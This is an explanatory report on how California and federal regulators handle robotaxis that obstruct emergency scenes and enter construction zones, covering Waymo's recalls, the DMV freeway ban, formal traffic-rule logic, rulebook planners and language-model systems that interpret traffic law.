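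San Francisco firefighters have filed at least 31 reports of robotaxis obstructing emergency operations since April 2025, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), which credits The Standard, a local news site. The problem recurs, but its frequency is unclear because firefighters may not report every case. Nobody has published a comparable count for human drivers, who also block fire engines.

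On 8 July 2026, in a letter to developers of driverless systems, the federal regulator, NHTSA (2026), described a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". He pointed out that human drivers who impede responders risk fines and even jail.

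NHTSA's public announcement of the letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, describes it as a "call to action". The letter asked companies to make the problem a priority, said the agency would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against developers that did not deal with significant safety concerns. It set no technical standard or specific penalty.

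Other companies have had failures similar to those in Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), which considered Waymo the obvious target for criticism. According to Live in the Future, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles in July, after an empty car that could not detect heavy smoke drove into a fire scene on 20 June.

In the letter, Morrison treats the problem as a fault in the car, while California's directive supplies the missing information from outside. Human drivers are expected to notice a fire engine without being sent a geofence, and it is reasonable to expect the same of a robotaxi. Directives are still useful because they can turn cars away before they come within sight of the scene.

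### Penalties and Senate Bill 1246

Assembly Bill 1777 sets no fine for missing the two-minute deadline, but the DMV can restrict a company's permit, for example by requiring a person in each car. It can also suspend the permit, normally after 30 days' written notice, or immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard. A company can have a restriction lifted by giving the DMV data that show how it has corrected the fault.

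A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice of noncompliance to its maker. The maker may contest the notice and normally has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, and under the statute it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

These powers matter only if the department uses them, and the Assembly Transportation Committee counted just two actions against manufacturers since California first authorised driverless vehicles. In one, in 2021, the department revoked Pony.ai's permit after a test car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. The committee's count predates the freeway order of November 2026.

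Senate Bill 1246 lets cities act for themselves. It became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the official summary, which includes these duties for companies:

- Send a local technician immediately after a crash or other incident, or when an emergency official or 911 centre asks for one.
- Maintain enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote assistance sessions that may run at once.
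- Tell local authorities at once where the cars are and what state they are in if a fleetwide failure may create a hazard.
- Report response times and obstructions to the DMV every quarter, for the department to publish as summary statistics.

The law also adds traffic control and parking enforcement staff to the group of emergency officials. The DMV has until July 2028 to set reasonable response times for technicians. Conklin points out that existing law does not require a company to send anyone to the scene.

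City attorneys and county counsel will be able to sue companies for civil penalties, which the court sets and the company pays to the city or county that brought the case. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum at $10,000 for obstructing responders for more than 30 minutes. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) also reports the 30-minute threshold. The 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco would have passed it, but a blockage like the one in Austin, which an officer cleared soon after arriving, would not. The penalty therefore encourages companies to retrieve stuck cars but does little to keep the road clear in the first few minutes, when an ambulance crew needs it most. For a company with thousands of cars, the published figures may be a stronger incentive than the fines.

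### Objections from the industry

In comments on a 2024 draft of the DMV rules, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' trade group, warned that the procedures for dealing with first responders "may not be efficient" and asked the department to exclude privately owned cars. The department granted only part of the request. Its geofencing requirement does not apply to level 3 cars, which have a person ready to take over, but it covers level 4 and level 5 vehicles under 10,001 pounds, including privately owned ones. Covering private cars seems right, since a car blocking a hydrant causes a fire crew the same problem whoever owns it.

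Federal law might override the requirements for a voice link and an indicator showing when a car is driving itself, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, because these are design requirements, which NHTSA regulates. The blog describes the geofencing duty as an addition to the "rules of the road", which states have traditionally set, so that duty is probably safer from a legal challenge. However, under California's statute, any conflicting NHTSA regulation would still take precedence.

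In July 2026, Congressman Kevin Mullin announced a bill that would set a similar rule nationwide. According to GrowSF, it would require a 24-hour hotline and compliance with responders' geofence requests within two minutes. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that the bill also covers training for first responders.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected to the bill more broadly, arguing that it would reset a two-year process that had only just produced new rules and would replace performance-based standards with rigid instructions. The complaint about timing is fair, because the legislature passed the second law within two months of the first taking effect. The complaint about rigidity is weaker for the technician rules, because the legislature left response times to the DMV. It is stronger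 for the requirement that remote drivers be in the United States, which regulates their location rather than how quickly they solve problems.

### Directives issued so far

No public record of an emergency geofencing directive under Assembly Bill 1777 had appeared by early December 2026. About three weeks after 1 July, Live in the Future wrote, without giving a source, that no official had issued one. Officials may have issued directives without announcing them, since the law requires neither officials nor companies to publish them.

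The time a company takes to act on a directive and the time its cars take to leave are therefore unknown. A city could measure both in a drill by sending a directive for a few quiet blocks and recording when the last car drives out. The company's logs would show when each car received the instruction, and a person on the corner could check whether the cars obeyed it.

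## Turning rules into limits on motion and ranking them when they conflict

A closure, speed limit or emergency directive that reaches a car has no effect until the planning software turns it into a limit on the car's path. Engineers usually treat fixed rules as obstacles. A red light becomes a wall across the stop line until the light changes, and a closed lane becomes ground the car cannot use. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) points out that this method does not extend well to rules about several road users, such as who may overtake whom. Researchers write those rules as logical formulas, and software can test a planned path against them. If no path satisfies every rule, the planner also needs a ranking of the rules. Wrong priorities caused one Waymo recall and may have caused another.

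### Writing a traffic rule as a formula

Temporal logic adds operators for time, such as "always" and "until", to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Researchers were using it to plan car movements by 2013. By 2015, Rizaldi and Althoff had translated parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic codes, into a related formal language. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* lists later papers on interstate and intersection rules.

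Esterle and colleagues worked through the German rules for dual carriageways. They split each rule into a premise, which describes when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the driver must then do. They added the exceptions to the premise and broke both parts down into labels that software can test. For example, German law forbids a driver who is being overtaken to speed up. As a formula, the rule is:

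□( right(i, j) ∧ near(i, j) ⇒ ¬acc(i) )

- □ means "at every moment".
- i is the car under test and j is any other vehicle.
- right(i, j) is true when i is to the right of j, and near(i, j) is true when they are less than three metres apart.
- ∧ means "and".
- ⇒ means "implies", so whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true too.
- ¬ means "not", and acc(i) is true when i accelerates at more than 0.5 m/s².

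The whole formula requires that whenever the car is to the right of another vehicle and within three metres of it, the car does not accelerate at more than 0.5 m/s².

The researchers had to choose both numbers because the law specifies neither. Sometimes a court has already set such a number. For example, German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and judges have set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h, which the researchers also applied to cars.

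Exceptions make a formula longer and require more context. For example, the ban on passing on the right does not apply in dense traffic, in exit and acceleration lanes, or on most roads in built-up areas, so a car needs a map or a sensor reading for each exception to tell whether the ban applies.

Esterle and colleagues checked recorded traffic in Germany and China against their formulas. In the German recording, drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. The researchers warn that a violation rate near 100% would probably mean the formula was wrong. The recordings also suggest that a car obeying every formula exactly will drive differently from the people around it.

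Some conflicts are in the law itself. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way. But where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let vehicles merge in turn. The traffic code does not make either rule an exception to the other, so a programmer has to decide which one takes priority.

### Checking a planned path

A planner generates many candidate paths, each a list of predicted positions and speeds. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026), each path covers three seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds. A monitor evaluates each formula along the path. For example, a path breaks the overtaking rule if it includes accelerating at 0.8 m/s² after one second, when a vehicle is predicted to be two metres to the left.

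If no vehicle is alongside, the premise is false and the formula counts as satisfied whatever the car does. The monitor gives the same result if a vehicle is there but the sensors have missed it, because the monitor can only check a path against what the car perceives.

When every available path breaks some rule, a yes-or-no answer is of little help because the planner has to compare how badly each path does so. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that works with measured quantities, provides a number for this called robustness. Suppose d is the distance in metres from the car to the edge of a closure, counted as negative inside it. The rule "stay out of the closure" is □(d ≥ 0), and its robustness is the smallest value of d along the path. A path that stays half a metre clear scores 0.5, and one that goes two metres into the closure scores −2.

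Halder and colleagues point out that this measure gives the same score to a car that drifts out of its lane and quickly returns as to one that drifts equally far and never returns. They therefore add a term for how long the violation lasts. Measuring only the duration also works badly. In one simulation, a car using such a measure left the road and failed to return.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026), a benchmark for driving software, scores violations of 19 rules. Its speeding score is the square of the excess speed, so driving 10 km/h over the limit counts 100 times as much as driving 1 km/h over. Its collision scores use kinetic energy, so a slow impact counts as less serious than a fast one. Each score includes a judgement about what makes a violation serious, and traffic law seldom makes that judgement explicitly.

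### Ranking the rules

A rule can be expressed as a score for each possible outcome, which is zero if the outcome complies and rises with the violation. The usual way to combine rules is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy instead proposed a rulebook, which is a set of rules ranked by priority.

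Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less than y does.

In other words, x may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. If every rule has its own rank, the planner compares two paths on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, as in alphabetical order.

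A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. Censi and colleagues use this to build a general rulebook for all countries, to which each region can add its own rules and priorities. They want national regulations, based on public debate, to set the priorities between conflicting rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied rulebooks to control, the calculation of the car's movements.

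### Two paths past a stopped vehicle

In a hypothetical example, a car on a freeway comes up behind a stopped vehicle. Cones close the lane to the car's right, where a crew is working 60 metres further on. The planner has two candidate paths. On the first, the car brakes and stops one metre behind the vehicle. On the second, it swerves between the cones and passes the vehicle with two metres to spare.

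| Rule | Brake and stop | Swerve between the cones |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the stopped vehicle (metres short of a 2 m gap) | 1 | 0 |
| Stay out of the closure (metres driven inside it) | 0 | 50 |

If avoiding the stopped vehicle ranks first, the planner swerves, because swerving scores 0 on that rule and braking scores 1. It never considers the closure rule. If staying out of the closure ranks first, the planner brakes, because braking scores 0 and swerving scores 50. Censi and colleagues give a similar example with four paths around an obstacle. When lane keeping ranks above clearance, the best path stays in the lane and passes close to the obstacle. When the two rules are swapped, that path ranks third.

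The first ranking seems sensible, since hitting a vehicle is worse than crossing a line of cones. The problem is that the rule treats stopping a little too close as a reason to enter a works area. Splitting it in two solves this:

1. Do not hit anyone or anything.
2. Stay out of the closure.
3. Keep two metres from other vehicles.

Neither path causes a collision, so the closure rule determines the choice and the car brakes. If the car were going too fast to stop, the braking path would end in a collision and the swerve would rank higher. If a worker also stood in the way of the swerve, both paths would break the first rule. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring such cases by the energy transferred to human bodies, which would favour hitting the vehicle.

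Weighting the rules would still require this kind of judgement. If one metre of clearance counts as much as 30 metres of closure, braking has a penalty of 30 and swerving a penalty of 50, so the car brakes. If the swerve takes the car through only 20 metres of closure, it swerves between the cones instead. Halder and colleagues object that weights depend heavily on the situation and are hard to tune. One advantage of weights is that a tiny gain on one rule cannot outweigh a huge loss on another. Under a strict ranking with clearance first, the car would enter the closure even if the gap were only one centimetre too small.

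Halder and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by sorting violations into bands, so that a driver 0.5 km/h over the limit and one 1 km/h over can count the same. They then combine the bands into a single number. In their example of a broken-down car, avoiding collisions ranks above making progress, and progress ranks above staying in lane:

score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

The collision band is 0 or 1, the progress band runs from 0 to 6 and the lane band from 0 to 3. The progress and lane rules together add at most 27 to a path's score, and any path that collides scores at least 32, so those two rules can never outweigh a collision. A path that passes the broken-down car and returns promptly to its lane scores 5, while one that stays in lane but makes little progress scores 20. This order suits an open road. If the neighbouring lane were a closed works area, the car would drive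 among the workers unless a separate closure rule ranked above progress.

With 12 ranked rules, the method took 0.38 seconds on average to plan a path in 1,750 simulated traffic scenes. Optimising the rules one after another took 4.9 seconds and found no workable path in 51% of the scenes. Even 0.38 seconds is long on a freeway, where a car at 65 mph covers 11 metres in that time. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a real car. They recommend that a remote operator or an automatic checker approve any deliberate rule violation, and that the car perform a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval does not come. At freeway speed, the approval would usually have to come from an automatic checker, because the car would travel about 145 metres if a person took five seconds to answer.

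Ranking also cannot correct a failure of perception. If the software does not recognise the cones as a closure, the swerve scores zero on the closure rule, and the car swerves under either order. From the roadside, the swerve would look the same whether the software ranked the closure too low or failed to recognise it.

### When the planner is unsure

Early rulebooks compared outcomes that had already happened, but a planner has to choose before it knows what other people will do. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) attaches a measure of risk and a tolerance to each rule. A path breaks a rule only by the amount its risk exceeds the tolerance. This also deals with the one-centimetre problem, since shortfalls within the tolerance count as zero.

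In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact. Avoiding a collision ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and passenger comfort come last, with no ranking between them.

| Path | Chance that someone steps out | Collision score if they do | Average collision score | Other rules broken |
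|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep going, move over 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing gently has the highest average score because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. If the designer accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, the car keeps going. Under a stricter limit, it brakes hard, or moves over if the lane rule allows a metre's deviation. Adjusting the tolerance changes what the car does but not the ranking.

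Likewise, suppose the software is 40% sure that a row of cones marks a closure. A planner that acts on the most likely interpretation would drive in, while one that allows at most a 1% chance of entering a works area would stay out. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) bring rulebooks closer to the software that steers and brakes.

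The right ranking also varies from place to place. Chang and colleagues calculate that their 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so they rank groups of rules instead of single rules. Across 92 scenes, their standard ranking matched people's preferences between pairs of paths about 81% of the time. This is close to the best that could be expected, since individual people agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time.

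Choosing a separate ranking for each scene raised the agreement to about 86%. Some gain was inevitable, because the researchers picked each ranking to fit people's judgements of that scene. When pedestrians came close to the car, the standard ranking favoured an evasive lane change, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. The rule about staying on the correct side of the road normally tests the whole car, and rewording it to test only the car's centre changed 69 of the choices between paths.

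### The school bus recall

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and wait until the signals go off. A simplified formula uses the operator U, which means "until":

□( (stopped ∧ signals on) ⇒ (stopped U signals off) )

In September 2025, Waymo cars began to break this rule after they had stopped. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 driving systems. The cars have features that keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including public and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle and move the car forward while the school bus was still signalling.

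These features had been in the cars for some time, but the problem appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes judged that a waiting car was impeding a priority vehicle. The wrong priority was harmless until the software made that judgement near a stopped school bus. Testing the prediction software alone could therefore have missed the fault, as could testing the priorities with the old predictions.

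The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. According to Waymo, the software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a signalling school bus.

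The filing establishes a priority error and the change that exposed it. It leaves the form's field for the cause blank and does not explain why the new predictions made a waiting car appear to be in the way. It also omits the number of events and does not specify whether Waymo's planner uses a ranked list, weights or a learned model. The recall is therefore evidence that priorities matter, but not that a rulebook would have prevented the fault. Waymo found the problem while investigating "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some had done so before, perhaps for other reasons.

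### The construction-zone recall

The cause of the next priority recall, 26E035, is much less clear. In Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned works, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a neighbouring lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

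That month, a car carrying a couple entered a construction zone with signs and lights and then sped up while police chased it, Elliot Slade told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It eventually left the highway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo decided on the recall on 8 June. It told NHTSA that the cars could enter construction zones at speed because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the zone. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) presents these causes as alternatives, but "and/or" also allows both in the same car.

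The filing's chronology is more specific about Phoenix, where Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs. For the Bay Area, it repeats the "and/or". Driving between cones to avoid another hazard would match the swerve in the worked example, but a car that mistook the cones for clutter could have made the same movement.

The first filing, of 17 June, promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols". According to NHTSA's copy of the 2 July update, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that has entered a zone. Slowing down when the car may be in a zone is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but by then the car may already be among the workers.

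The remedy covers both possible causes, so we can't tell from it which one was responsible. Neither filing gives the number of Bay Area cars that failed to recognise the zone or identifies the hazards they were avoiding, and both leave the cause field blank. Waymo's engineers could probably separate the causes by replaying each car's recorded data with the closure marked correctly. If a car still entered, its priorities were wrong, and if it stayed out, it had originally failed to recognise the closure. If Waymo ran such a test, it has not published the results.

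Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update. It did not say whether only updated cars returned at first.

### California's freeway order

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

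The California DMV responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. After the order became public on 17 November, MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that it applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. It noted that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions after the May events.

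The June remedy therefore did not prevent a further failure, but none of the reports gives a cause, so it is unclear which part of the remedy was inadequate. The software may have missed the closure on US 101, or recognised it and given it too little weight. The operational measures may also have failed if the closure was missing from the data Waymo used for planned works.

The traffic break may be a different problem, because no sign or closure record marks one and the car has to infer from the patrol cars' movements that it must stay behind them. If its software has no rule for this, changing the priorities will not help. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and the reports of the I-280 incident do not mention one.

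Waymo's filings and the DMV's account record at least 16 cars entering freeway work zones between April and November, 15 of them on three days. This suggests that cars with the same software repeated the same mistake. An operator that treated the first entry as a report of an unmapped closure could have diverted some of the later cars, but it is unclear how many because the public accounts do not give the time between entries.

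Waymo extended the pause to its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, "to evaluate our performance", according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Waymo said that the US 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. Potter also quotes Waymo calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but Scripps News shows the phrase came from a June statement about a CNN investigation, before the November events.

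Waymo also points out that its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That average covers all of its driving, and freeway construction zones are too small a part of it for the figure to show how safe the cars are there. The DMV was concerned about the danger to construction workers, and a car can put them at risk many times without hitting anyone.

Philip Koopman, the car safety researcher who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco blackout, called the order "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He expected it to affect airport trips most, because they are slow on surface streets.

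The restriction will stay until Waymo shows the department that it has effectively corrected how its vehicles both detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said it was continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, which the restriction on driverless permits does not appear to prohibit. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), which describes the ban more broadly as covering testing, reported that it was still in force around 20 November. The state had not announced lifting it by early December.

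## Giving written law to language models that drive

A programmer who writes traffic rules as formulas has to encode every rule and exception by hand, and repeat the work for each country. A newer method leaves the law as text. In each situation, a language model finds the provisions that apply and works out what they require. This could cover far more law than anyone has written as formulas, but in published tests the models have often picked the wrong provisions or misjudged which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

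### From a driver's handbook to a legal library

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that gives GPT-4 the car's plan, a description of the scene, anything unexpected, and the local driver's handbook. In one example, a car in New York City plans to turn right at a red light, and the cross traffic honks. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, and software finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them. GPT-4 then changes the plan because the city bans right turns on red unless a sign allows them.

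The measured benefit was small. Li and colleagues trained a planner on drives in Singapore and tested it on drives in Boston. With the handbook's guidance, its average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and its collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. They considered the method too slow to control a car and sensitive to errors in the scene description.

One of their showcase answers is also incomplete. For an ambulance approaching from behind on a German highway, the advice is to move right, but in slow traffic, drivers in the left-hand lane must move left so that the ambulance can pass between the lanes.

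Later that year, *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the handbook with a small legal library for Boston, made up of two articles of the city's traffic rules, 12 sections of Massachusetts law, two chapters of the state driver's manual, 12 court cases and ten unwritten driving norms.

### Four steps from a scene to a requirement

The car's software first has to describe the scene. In Cai and colleagues' system, a vision-language model examines the camera images, lists the road users, signs and lane markings, and writes a short search query. An omission here affects everything that follows. If the description of a closed ramp leaves out the cones, the search returns the ordinary rules for entering a freeway, and the car will drive into the roadworks even if the later steps all work correctly.

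The software then searches the library using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It converts the query and every paragraph into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. Cai and colleagues' system selects the paragraphs closest to the query, searches those sentence by sentence, and keeps the best five sentences.

A search of traffic law by meaning alone can easily return the wrong state's law, because two states' laws on red lights may use nearly the same words and differ in one exception. A safer design first uses the car's position to choose which documents to search, then compares meanings. *DriveMCP* (2026), a design for driver assistance, keeps a separate pack of rules for each jurisdiction. *MILD* (2026), a system that mediates between a car and its human driver, includes the jurisdiction in each query to a versioned store of rules.

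A car sometimes needs local law as well as state law. New York State generally allows a right turn on red and New York City does not, so a car in the city that retrieves only state law will get the wrong answer. The library also has to switch to an amended law on the day it takes effect. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of driving knowledge across countries, includes a handbook for each country and a warning to check it against current official sources.

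Using the wrong law can be dangerous. Cai and colleagues tested a scene in Singapore in which the car plans to turn right on red, which is legal in Boston but illegal in Singapore. Because Singapore drives on the left, the turn would take the car across oncoming traffic. The system gave the right answer once the researchers replaced the Boston documents with Singapore's, without writing new rules. In deployed cars, software would have to make that switch at every border.

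The next step is to decide which retrieved provisions apply. *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) concerns one part of this problem, whether a sign governs a particular lane. For example, a speed limit beside an exit may apply only to cars taking the exit. *GeoDrive-Bench* identifies a related failure, in which models recognise the scene correctly but do not apply the local rule.

Cai and colleagues have the model sort the provisions into mandatory rules and safety guidelines. An action that breaks only a guideline, such as accelerating over an empty crosswalk, counts as legal but unsafe.

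Finally, the model has to give the planner a requirement it can act on. "Slow down for the works", for example, does not include a speed. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model approve or reject actions from a short list, such as turning left, changing lanes or going forward while slowing down. The list is too short for some laws because it has no action for stopping until a flagger waves the car on.

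A test of the system used 30 written scenarios, which gave 76 pairs of a scenario and an action. The model judged 82% of the pairs correctly without the library and all of them with it. The library helped most with local rules. Without it, for instance, the model wrongly judged that passing a stopped school bus on a divided road was illegal. On real camera images, the system was right in 32 of 35 scenes.

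The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers drew their scenarios from Boston's traffic code and driving manual, the same kind of material the library held. A full legal library would also contain many more provisions that resemble the right one. The researchers ran the system in a car on the UCLA campus while a person drove, but they report only examples from that test, with no accuracy figure.

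Each decision took two seconds with a full explanation and 0.67 seconds with only the verdicts and rule numbers. At 30 mph a car travels 27 metres in two seconds and nine metres in 0.67 seconds. Cai and colleagues argue that these times are short enough for high-level decisions made about once a second, though only the shorter output meets that pace. They leave steering and braking to other software.

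### "Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving"

In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) focus on finding the right legal provisions. They point out that a free-text search for "work zone" may return general speed limits instead of the special rules for roadworks, so they label both laws and scenes with the same set of tags.

The tags form a tree with 227 nodes, which the researchers built from three international standards. Its main branches cover the road, infrastructure, traffic management, the environment, objects and digital information. A T-junction, for example, is a type of intersection, which belongs to the road branch. The researchers split four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each describing one kind of scene.

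Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open language model, checks each provision against each tag and decides, yes or no, whether the provision describes a scene with the feature that the tag names. The researchers keep the model's parameters fixed and train an "anchor" for each tag, a string of 20 artificial "words" that goes into the prompt and helps the model distinguish that tag from similar ones. When all the tags shared a single anchor, the matching score fell from 0.804 to 0.260.

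When the car encounters a scene, the software collects the scene's tags and adds every broader tag above them in the tree. It retrieves a provision only if the scene has all of the provision's tags. The model then sorts the retrieved provisions into things the car must do and things it must not do, and extracts the required behaviour from each.

The researchers compared their method with other ways of using the same model. They measured tag matching by recall, the share of correct tags that a method found, and precision, the share of its chosen tags that were correct. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

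| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | Word overlap, must do | Word overlap, must not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 | 0.234 | 0.152 |
| Model fine-tuned on the law | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 | 0.364 | 0.321 |
| Retrieval from a graph of linked passages | 0.866 | 0.037 | 0.070 | 0.314 | 0.390 |
| Tag tree with anchors | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.772 |

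The model alone assigned far too many tags. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk" as well, because these things usually occur together. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, instead made the model miss most of the correct tags. Jian and colleagues report gains of 29.1%, 36.9% and 38.2% over the best alternative, but these are differences in percentage points (0.804 minus 0.513, for example). In relative terms, F1 for matching rose by more than half and both overlap scores roughly doubled.

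The last two columns come from a separate test on OnSite, a Chinese collection of 5,897 traffic scenarios. The researchers divided the scenarios into segments and merged those with identical tags, leaving 896 combinations. They wrote the correct requirements for each by hand and measured how many words the model's answers shared with theirs.

Word overlap is a crude measure of legal accuracy. "Do not overtake a vehicle turning left" and "Do not overtake a vehicle turning right" share six of their seven words, so a wrong answer would score 0.86. The scenes also came already tagged, so the results exclude the mistakes a car's cameras would add.

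The matching errors could matter more than they appear to from the scores. With a precision of 0.763, about one in four of the tags assigned to a provision is wrong. Because the software retrieves a provision only when the scene has all of its tags, each wrong tag makes the car less likely to receive the law. An operator that tagged new laws this way without checking the tags would therefore tend to miss rules that apply. The car can also miss rules when the scene lacks a tag it should have. For example, if the car does not register roadworks, the software retrieves no provision tagged "work zone".

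Jian and colleagues also used the method to attach legal requirements to more than 1,500 kilometres of mapped road in nine robotaxi areas in the United States and China. For rules that depend only on the road, a car with such a map does not have to run a language model while it drives. However, the accuracy tests covered Chinese law, and the researchers report no comparable scores for the American roads.

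In the other setting, a monitor in the boot checked 20 automated cars during a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads among simulated vehicles and pedestrians, in 15 situations designed to provoke violations. More than half of the cars failed to yield to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crossings, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the violations the monitor reported, but the researchers do not say how many it missed.

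### DriveCombo and rules that conflict

Drivers often have to follow several rules at once. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this, using about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on the traffic rules of the United States, China, Britain, Japan and Australia. Each question shows four frames from a simulated drive and has four possible answers.

To make the questions, the researchers split the rules into single instructions and paired those that concern the same action, such as overtaking. Two rules conflict if one requires the action and the other forbids it, or if no speed satisfies both of their limits. A language model discarded pairs that could not occur together, and other software turned the rest into scenes. In one example, a cone has fallen in the car's lane at night, and a rule bars lane changes when the driver cannot confirm a safe distance.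 The correct answer is to stay in the lane.

GPT-5 pro scored highest of the 14 models at every level when given images. With written descriptions, it led at every level except the third, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.9%.

| Level | What the question combines | GPT-5 pro, images | GPT-5 pro, written description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One rule | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| 2 | Fixed rules, such as signs and markings | 83.7% | 87.0% |
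| 3 | Rules about other road users | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| 4 | Fixed rules and rules about other road users | 69.8% | 75.8% |
| 5 | Rules that conflict | 44.2% | 47.4% |

Guessing would score 25%, and the weakest model scored 25.1% on the conflicts. Thirty human drivers correctly answered more than 98% of a sample from each level. GPT-5 pro gained about three points on the conflicts when it read a description instead of viewing images, so poor vision explains little of the gap. GPT-5 pro's score on conflicts fell to 34.8% when a scene had five rules instead of two.

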